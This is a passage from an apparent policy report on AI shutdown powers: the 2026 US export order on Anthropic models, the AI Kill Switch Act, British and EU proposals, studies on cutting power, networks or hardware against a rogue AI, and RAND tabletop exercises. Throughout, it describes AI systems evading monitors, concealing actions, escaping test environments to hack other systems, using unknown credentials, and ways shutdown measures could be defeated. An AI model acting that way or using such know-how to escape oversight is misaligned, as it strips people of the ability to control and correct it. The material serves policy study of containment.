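Lutnick could act this fast because he used an "is informed" letter, which lets the export control agency BIS tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of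 this one unprecedented.

It is doubtful whether the law allowed the ban on foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One covers exports for military intelligence use by a set of countries that includes China and Russia, so it hardly explains a ban on foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology.

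Both provisions also require an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has stated that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government could reply that foreigners can distil a model by asking it enough questions. The essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer a finished program's source code, yet the rules don't treat handing over the program as a release.

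Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more favorable to the government and calls the legal framework plausible. Export law clearly covers the weights, and arguably covers answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon. But Rozenshtein notes that the House had passed a separate bill in January to bring remote access under export law, because that law had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government withdrew the restriction a week later.

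The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Four members of Congress, including Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence and the legal basis. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic. That date would be useful for emergency planning because Anthropic's compliance took hours, but outsiders have not been able to time the decision that came before it.

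The department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had restored worldwide access by the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days.

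The American government can get a model off the market in an evening if the model runs on its developer's own servers and the developer obeys. That would not have been enough if Anthropic had lost control of a model. An export licence governs who may use a model, so Anthropic could lawfully have had American staff keep both models running in its data centres, and a model trying to escape would still have had computers to run on.

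### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the US government order the model itself to be stopped. Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. A company would have duties under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

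At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. That is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the threshold would lie between the European Union's 10^25 and the 10^26 in the revoked American order. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 3.6 months, a model that needs $200 million of compute today would need only $100 million in under four months. The annual update gives officials a chance to adjust the threshold as costs fall.

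The bill introduced by Reps. Lieu and Moran would require companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the whole system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill also establishes a graduated response, but under the bill's text the Secretary would only have to consider requiring one. The possible steps include slowing the model down, disabling one capability, suspending the model, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

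The government's power to intervene depends on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
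- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires harm. If the Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then decides that a covered incident "has occurred", the Secretary can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must keep the weights and logs for investigators, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

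A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the petition counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill is much slower at getting information to the government. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In the invented incident, staff confirmed the alarm at 4 a.m. and the model would have been beyond reach by 9, so a company that used its full 15 days would have made the emergency power irrelevant. If a shutdown took 90 minutes, as the Commerce Department seems to have expected in June, the order would have had to go out by 7.30. That leaves three and a half hours, early on a Saturday, for a phone call, consultations with two other senior officials and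 a formal decision.

The government could fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking other parts of the law. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's revenue. But $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose less by paying the fine than by switching the model off. The government could impose the fines only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. To stop a large company that refused to obey, the government would probably need a court order, which the Attorney General could seek.

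Another provision weakens the duty to have a working switch. If a technical defect causes a violation, the bill does not treat it as a violation as long as the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency could therefore argue that it had broken no rule if it repaired the switch within that time. The bill does not require companies to test the switch beforehand.

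### Hard cases

**A model that escapes during a test.** The bill excludes all four kinds of incident if they happen in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, but it leaves unclear whether the bill covers an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The sponsors say their bill deals with this incident. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a model acts outside the test environment would make that much clearer.

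The sponsors also cite the June dispute over Fable 5, which fits no better. Tricking a model into finding software flaws does not make it hide anything or resist a shutdown, and nobody reported ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The government would have to argue that the model was pursuing an unintended goal because it had disobeyed its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context".

**An internal model that no customer has used.** A laboratory with a powerful model but no product would have no duties under the bill, however dangerous the model was. The bill is less clear about a company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one to itself. The revenue has to come from "such technology". If that means the particular model, the internal one is exempt, but so is every new commercial model until the year after it starts to earn money. The sponsors can hardly want that, so the bill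 more likely requires a company that qualifies through one product to be able to stop all its large models. The list of required abilities mentions inference but not training, so it is unclear whether the government could stop a training run.

The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a programming interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", which probably doesn't include publishing the weights for anyone to download. A cloud company that ran an open-weight model for paying customers could be covered, but it could stop only its own copies. Lieu has emphasised models whose weights are secret, arguing in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that these are the ones already hacking other companies. That is a fair reason to start with them, but the bill would cover a smaller share of the danger as open-weight models catch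 up.

The same gap affects an escaped copy of a secret model. In the invented incident, the copies were starting up at two cloud companies. The Secretary could send an order to the AI company, but it did not control the rented servers. The cloud companies did, but merely renting out a server does not seem to count as operating the model on it. More generally, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that each way of stopping a system, from blocking an internet address to disconnecting a chip, has its own owner, who may not be the developer. Whoever issues the order must first find out where the incident is coming from and which owner can stop it with the least disruption. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that officials could not quickly cut off electricity within the law, and the bill gives nobody new authority over it.

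The bill's definitions also cover foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that earned $500 million from a large enough model would have the same duties as OpenAI. The Secretary could investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", which in practice means with the other government's permission. Fines would be effective against a company with offices or customers in the United States, but would have very little effect on one without either. The compute threshold would also exempt some foreign models. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would cost roughly $4 million to train at the same assumed price, although the bill's word "developed" might also cover the cost of earlier experiments.

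### Britain and the European Union

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a different approach in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it. ControlAI, a campaign group that also supports Lieu's bill, says in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal. The full text appears in Hansard's record of the 16 June Commons debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

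| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to shut down | The AI company | The data centre |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | The minister reasonably believes that AI has helped to compromise important computer systems and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Preparation | The ability to stop the model | Shutdown equipment, secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises |
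| Report to the legislature | Compulsory, with no deadline | Within seven days, with a debate soon afterwards if possible |
| Legal challenge | Petition to the Secretary, or appeal to a federal court | The High Court, if the minister enforces the rules by closing a site or turning systems off |
| Restarting | No conditions | Only after an incident report and steps to prevent a repeat |

The British version is better designed for emergencies. A minister would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a dangerous compromise had happened, whereas the American Secretary has to determine that an incident has occurred. The operators would also have practised. The order applies to the data centre, so it would work against an open-weight model whose developer was abroad, as long as the model was running in a British data centre. But like the American bill, the British version does not cover internal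 models, because the AI has to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The powers also would not have existed until the government created them through later regulations.

Shutting down British data centres would not stop a model running in Virginia. The British government made a similar argument when it rejected the idea, saying that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). This is a good reason not to rely on a shutdown power but a weaker reason not to have one, because an attack on British hospitals might come from a British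 data centre that the minister would have no specific power to close.

In October the government proposed powers of its own. A new clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Inspections could improve detection, but they would not themselves stop a model.

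Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A market restriction, like the American export order, limits who can use a model. It could protect Europeans from a dangerous product, but would not stop the model running in its developer's data centre in California.

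The Commission's first big cases may show how quickly it can act. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Even if the investigations open in December, that will be about five months after OpenAI's incident. Some lawyers argue that the European law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the law has much the same gap as the American bill, because it does not apply to the testing in which the most serious known escapes began.

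### The case against a shutdown power

In October, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill names the decision-maker, but the criticism applies to its triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology has already found deception in deployed systems, and a single case of a model concealing an action from a monitor would be a covered incident. If such cases are common, the Secretary could find grounds to act against almost any large model at almost any time, and the main limit would be that the action must be proportionate. Yet the Secretary might have no power over an obvious escape that began in a test.

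Wide triggers make abuse easier, and the June order shows why people worry about it. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, which was challenging the decision in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities in the same way. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That is some evidence that Anthropic was not singled out, although officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request of OpenAI.

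The sponsors present their bill as an answer to this problem. Lieu's office describes the June order as an awkward use of export law and says that the new law would provide "clear authority and process". The bill would be an improvement, because it defines the grounds for a shutdown and requires a report to Congress and review by a court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, provided that it rested on outside assessment and guarded against political favouritism. The bill requires no outside assessment, and a shutdown order under it has no expiry date. It also leaves the export power as it is, so a future Commerce Secretary could still choose that quicker route, which has fewer safeguards. An order that lapsed after two weeks unless a judge extended it would be harder to misuse and could be issued just as quickly.

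Others argue that a shutdown would do more harm than the AI. In the Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen consider the rogue-AI scenarios behind the bill science fiction and a poor basis for policy. The June order did cause harm. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been using the model, and CEPA, a think tank, argued that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them. However, Anthropic's older models stayed available, which must have reduced the harm for many customers. This supports the bill's idea of moving work to an earlier version first. That option would be much more valuable if companies had to keep such a version ready, which the bill doesn't clearly require.

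CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, argues that compulsory shutdown switches for AI would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an American encryption chip of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The comparison is weak for models that run on their developer's servers. The bill lets the company control the switch, and any company can already turn off its own computers, so the switch would give an attacker little new power. The comparison would be a stronger argument against switches built into chips, or against any system that let officials shut down a model remotely.

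Supporters also claim a commercial benefit. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust agents more if somebody can stop them, and he compares the switch to the brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems. Neither point answers the objections about government power, because Congress could pass the bill's requirement for a reliable switch without giving any official the right to order a company to use it.

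### Where the proposals stand

The US House of Representatives lists the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal. Lieu wanted to pass it before the end of the year. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and start over. Its prospects may be better there because Lieu's party won both houses in the November elections (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*), but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

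Representative Tom Kean has also introduced kill switch legislation, and the Senate has a related bill, S. 5417. Both face the same deadline. The deadline does not apply to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

Britain's cybersecurity bill had reached the House of Lords by 21 August, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed shutdown powers again there. The government rejected the idea days later, so neither his version nor Sobel's is likely to become law. The government's own inspection clause is much more likely to pass, but ministers would have to consult the industry and write further regulations before anyone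 could use it.

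## Feasibility studies of cutting power, networks or hardware

An order to shut down an AI system is useful only if someone can carry it out. DW explains that the AI Kill Switch Act relies on software instead of a physical switch. If the software failed, people could still try to cut off the system's electricity, network or hardware.

Two studies examine how feasible it is to shut off power, networks or hardware. An October 2026 white paper by Colgan and colleagues for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab considers cutting the power to American data centres. Vermeer's 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three drastic measures that could reach the whole world. Both studies were done on paper, and the best physical evidence comes from accidents on the American power grid.

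### A ladder of six responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with disconnection from the grid as the last resort.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer and the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords | The developer and the cloud company | It has access that nobody knows about |
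| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force network companies to cut the data centre's connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
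| 6. Disconnect the data centre from the grid | The electricity company, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system has computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues see signs that the first two steps are already unreliable. In tests, AI agents may have been able to evade monitoring, and agents have used passwords and accounts that their operators didn't know about. The sixth step is the most disruptive and the least precise, because cutting a shared data centre's grid connection affects every company with computers there.

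The sixth step would be needed only if the other five had failed. If each of the five failed independently 30 per cent of the time, all of them would fail in about 1 incident in 400. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a hostile system would try to make all five fail together. If it succeeded in 5 per cent of incidents, all five would fail in about 1 incident in 19, and nearly all of the risk would come from failures with a shared cause. Another software safeguard would then help less than a single measure that the system couldn't influence, which is the main attraction of a physical switch.

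### When a power cut would be useful

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. If a system could set itself up on other computers faster than people could detect it and issue an order, cutting the power at one site would probably achieve nothing.

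In their example, a medium-sized company has adapted a leading developer's model into an AI agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies, and starts extracting money from them. The developer licensed the model but has no control over the agent or its hardware, and the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

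In this example, the data centre's operator could switch off the machines without involving the electricity company. It might hesitate, because a paying customer would be insisting that nothing was wrong and the operator could be liable for a mistake. A rental contract that let the operator disconnect a customer at an official's request would reduce that problem without a new law.

Colgan and colleagues see a court order as the realistic way to force a shutdown if the companies refuse to act, and cutting grid power as a weak fallback. But getting a court order could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026).

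Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the agent's computers, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The computers are harder to find than a training run because the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

### Data centres that lose the grid

The evidence on backup power comes from northern Virginia, an area near Washington with a great many data centres. On 22 July 2026, many of them abruptly switched from grid power to their own generators after a routine fault on the transmission network.

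Estimates of the size of this event have grown. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* gave an early figure of 3.1 gigawatts (GW) in about 30 seconds. Three weeks later, Howland (2026) reported 3.8 GW in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. The most recent figure, nearly 3.9 GW, comes from a November notice by PJM Interconnection (2026), the largest American grid operator, which manages the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region. PJM called it the largest such transfer in its history.

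In July 2024 about 70 Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid after a transmission failure, and in February 2025 about 40 switched to backup generators after a fault on a high-voltage line, according to Awesome Capital (2026), an investment blog. Both events involved less than 2 GW. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

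These accidents are better evidence than a planned test would be, because they involved dozens of working sites and came without warning. There is some doubt about how many servers stayed on, since PJM measures electricity demand and not what the computers are doing. The accidents are also weak evidence of how long the sites could have lasted without grid power, because the grid was still working and the sites could return to it.

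How long backup power lasts depends mostly on fuel. Batteries usually supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Many data centres store enough diesel for a day or two, though the amount varies a lot, and they can order more. In the invented incident of the coding agent, staff confirmed the alarm five hours before the model would have got beyond their reach. If they had cut grid power at that moment, any site with more than five hours of fuel would have kept running past that point.

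Officials could also block fuel deliveries. A 100-megawatt data centre running on diesel generators burns roughly 25,000 litres an hour, assuming 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so it would need most of a tanker lorry's load every hour. A blockade would work within days, which might be soon enough to stop an agent that has been extorting money for weeks, but not one that is about to spread.

Some sites hardly depend on the grid. Bode (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, describes a lawsuit over 57 gas turbines that power the AI company xAI's data centres near Memphis. To cut the power there, officials would have to stop the turbines or the gas supply.

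The July event also gives an idea of the damage a deliberate cut could do. PJM (2026) reported in September that its operators and those of the local electricity company, Dominion, had to act quickly to correct imbalances and spikes in voltage and frequency. Lights flickered as far away as Chicago, according to ZURB. A government that cut off every data centre in northern Virginia at once would cause a similar shock, though the operators could prepare and disconnect the sites in stages instead. Disconnecting a single 100 MW site would be much safer, since it would remove less than 3 per cent as much demand.

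Grid operators are now trying to prevent such events. PJM asked the federal electricity regulator in November to approve rules that would keep data centres connected during faults. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, submitted its own proposal the same month, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) argues that NERC's investigation of the 2024 event had already shown why such rules were coming. The rules should make the grid more stable, but they wouldn't make it easier to switch off a data centre on purpose.

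### Who may cut off the electricity

American officials have some emergency powers over data centres' electricity, but these are for shortages. The grid operator PJM has proposed a procedure that would force data centres to use their backup generators when supplies run dangerously low. PJM said it did not currently have the authority to curtail their power and would need others' cooperation, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot.

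The federal Energy Department can grant emergency permission for a similar measure. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the department did so six times between May and July 2026 for PJM and another grid operator, the Southwest Power Pool. The two operators, which together cover 30 states, said they had not yet needed to use the permission.

Texas passed a stronger law in June 2025 that directs regulators to set standards requiring data centres and other large users to be disconnected in grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. The same equipment and procedures could help contain a dangerous AI agent, but such an agent would not count as a grid emergency unless it attacked the grid.

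All these measures achieve their purpose once a data centre stops drawing power from the grid, but they would fail as containment if its computers kept running on diesel.

A president might try to stretch the existing powers. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump had the Energy Department use powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop electricity companies from retiring old coal plants. A government that reads the law so broadly might order a company to disconnect a data centre and defend the order in court later. Colgan and colleagues ask what officials could do swiftly within the law, so their conclusion doesn't rule this out. But the electricity company might refuse to obey an order that may not be legal, and the data centre would still have its generators.

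A more useful law would require the data centre's operator to shut off the generators and batteries as well as the grid supply. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain was a partial exception, because it would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. Kill switches built into chips would also avoid the problem of backup power, but they exist mostly as designs.

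### Measures with global reach

Even a complete power cut at one site does not stop copies of an AI system running elsewhere. Powerful AI systems run across many machines, so "there's no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. If operators had an independent 95 per cent chance of shutting down each site in time, they would stop a system running at ten sites 60 per cent of the time, and one running at fifty sites only 8 per cent.

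Vermeer considers the extreme case, in which an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens human well-being and the survival of the American government. The paper covers three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a very fast pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded in space that induces high voltages in electronics on the ground. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a 1-centimetre conductor would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. However, a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded.

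The pulse is also close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

Using nuclear explosions to create an electromagnetic pulse and disable an AI's computers would do enormous damage to everyone else. Vermeer thinks the pulse might disrupt power lines even if it failed to destroy computers, so data centres could keep running on diesel after most homes had lost electricity. People would also lose equipment they needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Nobody can find out how well the pulse would work without setting one off. Vermeer concludes that it may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to particular data centres would be better if people knew which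 ones to target.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer divides into three methods:

- **Routing.** Networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew this information together, most of the internet would become unreachable. The American government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most of them are probably foreign.
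- **Domain names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States, so Vermeer considers this method more tractable. But many computers keep their own copies of the records, and it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. Vermeer also doubts that a capable AI would need domain names, which exist for the convenience of people.
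- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Closing the busiest would disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible in any useful time.

An internet shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, the armed forces and the control systems of factories and power stations. At best it would contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate. A measure is worth taking if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm it does. A shutdown would do great harm and probably has a low chance of success, so it could be justified only if the AI threatened something close to the end of civilisation and the people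 in charge were fairly sure of it.

The third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue system. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. The other would hunt for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Vermeer expects either version to do less damage to infrastructure than the other two options. But digital vermin would also take computing power from the machines' owners, and people might lose control of the tool. A built-in kill switch would help people keep control, but the rogue system might find and use it.

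Vermeer warns that a hunter AI might need as much independence as the rogue system it targets to compete with it. He sees a possible advantage for a hunter under human control, because its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system might have only the computers it could break into. That advantage would disappear if the rogue system already controlled large data centres.

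Vermeer considers specialised AI the most promising of the three, though still highly speculative, and suggests combining the options. The specialised AI would hunt down the rogue system first, and an internet shutdown would then stop the surviving copies from spreading. Because the specialised AI also needs the network, an early shutdown would cut it off, but waiting too long would give the rogue system more time to spread.

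The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. Its negative findings are more convincing than its positive ones. Simple counts of explosions, cables and foreign companies make the first two options look impractical, whereas the case for hunter AI depends on software that nobody has built.

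### Matching the measure to the incident

Cutting the power or the network is most useful when a system runs at one or a few known sites and its developer can't or won't stop it. If the developer can stop it, shutting it down through software is faster and does less damage. If nobody knows where the copies are, people have to find them before cutting their power or network access.

| Situation | Most suitable measure | What a test could measure |
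|---|---|---|
| One known site, with an operator who cooperates | The operator switches off the machines and their backup power | Time from the request until the last server stops |
| One known site, with an operator who refuses | A court order, with a grid cut and a fuel blockade as backstops | Time to get the order, and hours of fuel on site |
| Several known sites in one country | Operators shut the sites down together, in stages if the load is large | Share of sites that stop before a deadline |
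| Copies around the world | No measure that anyone has tested | How well hunter software removes harmless copies from an isolated test network |

The first of these tests would be fairly cheap. An operator could cut grid and backup power to one hall of spare machines and time how long the last server took to stop. Repeating this at several dozen sites would replace the invented 95 per cent with a measured figure. The operator could also disconnect the hall from the internet and have outsiders look for connections the staff had missed.

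Backup fuel would take even less effort to check. Regulators could ask the operator of each large data centre how many hours it can run without grid power or fuel deliveries, and verify a sample of the answers by inspecting the tanks. They would then know whether cutting grid power could shut each site down within hours or would take days.

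## Exercises that rehearse an AI emergency

Even if an operator can switch off a data centre in minutes, somebody first has to decide to do it. Tabletop exercises let officials and company staff practise such decisions. The organisers describe an invented emergency, and the players discuss what they would do in their assigned roles, without touching real computers.

RAND has published the most detailed accounts. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe a format that takes two hours and requires no preparation from the players:

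1. An expert briefs 10 to 16 players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and answers their questions.
2. The players act as the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator, playing the national security adviser, asks what they want to achieve and what they would recommend.
3. The crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again.
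4. The players look back at their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

Notetakers record the discussion. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs, looking for questions the players couldn't answer and for abilities and plans they wished they had.

RAND uses games because it expects crises to drive most American policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Games are useful for exploring a problem when nobody yet knows which factors are important, which is a more modest aim than measuring how well a government would respond.

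### An attack with no known culprit

Four groups played the Robot Insurgency scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first round, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents have spread around the world, are taking over factories and don't communicate.

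The players' recommendations depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and thought the United States should prepare for further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China to join an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess would be damaging.

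The players therefore also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps are good candidates to authorise in advance in a playbook, because officials could take them before the investigation was finished.

Every group wanted to shut down infected machines, but the players doubted that the government could do so selectively, or perhaps at all. They also didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Colgan and colleagues later examined the law and engineering of data centres and reached a similar conclusion about electricity, which makes the players' doubts more convincing.

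Some problems came up in every run, and others in only one or two:

| What the players raised | Groups, out of four |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | 4 |
| Whether more attacks would follow | 4 |
| Whether a selective shutdown was possible | 4 |
| The need to work with China against a rogue AI | 4 |
| Backup systems for critical infrastructure | 4 |
| How the public would react | 2 |
| Security and civil rights risks of built-in shutdown switches | 2 |
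| Communications that the AI had not compromised | 1 |

The last row is worrying because all four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the networks they would use to coordinate. If each group has a one in four chance of noticing a problem like this, the chance that at least one of four groups will notice it is about 68 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes eleven groups.

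In the second round, every group wanted to attack the AI agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, an option that Vermeer's study found doubtful. An exercise can produce ideas, but engineers have to find out which would work.

The players also thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about containment, because the designers skipped the week in which it might have worked and began the second round with the agents already spread worldwide. The players also had a confirmed culprit, whereas real officials might have to make their most drastic decisions without one.

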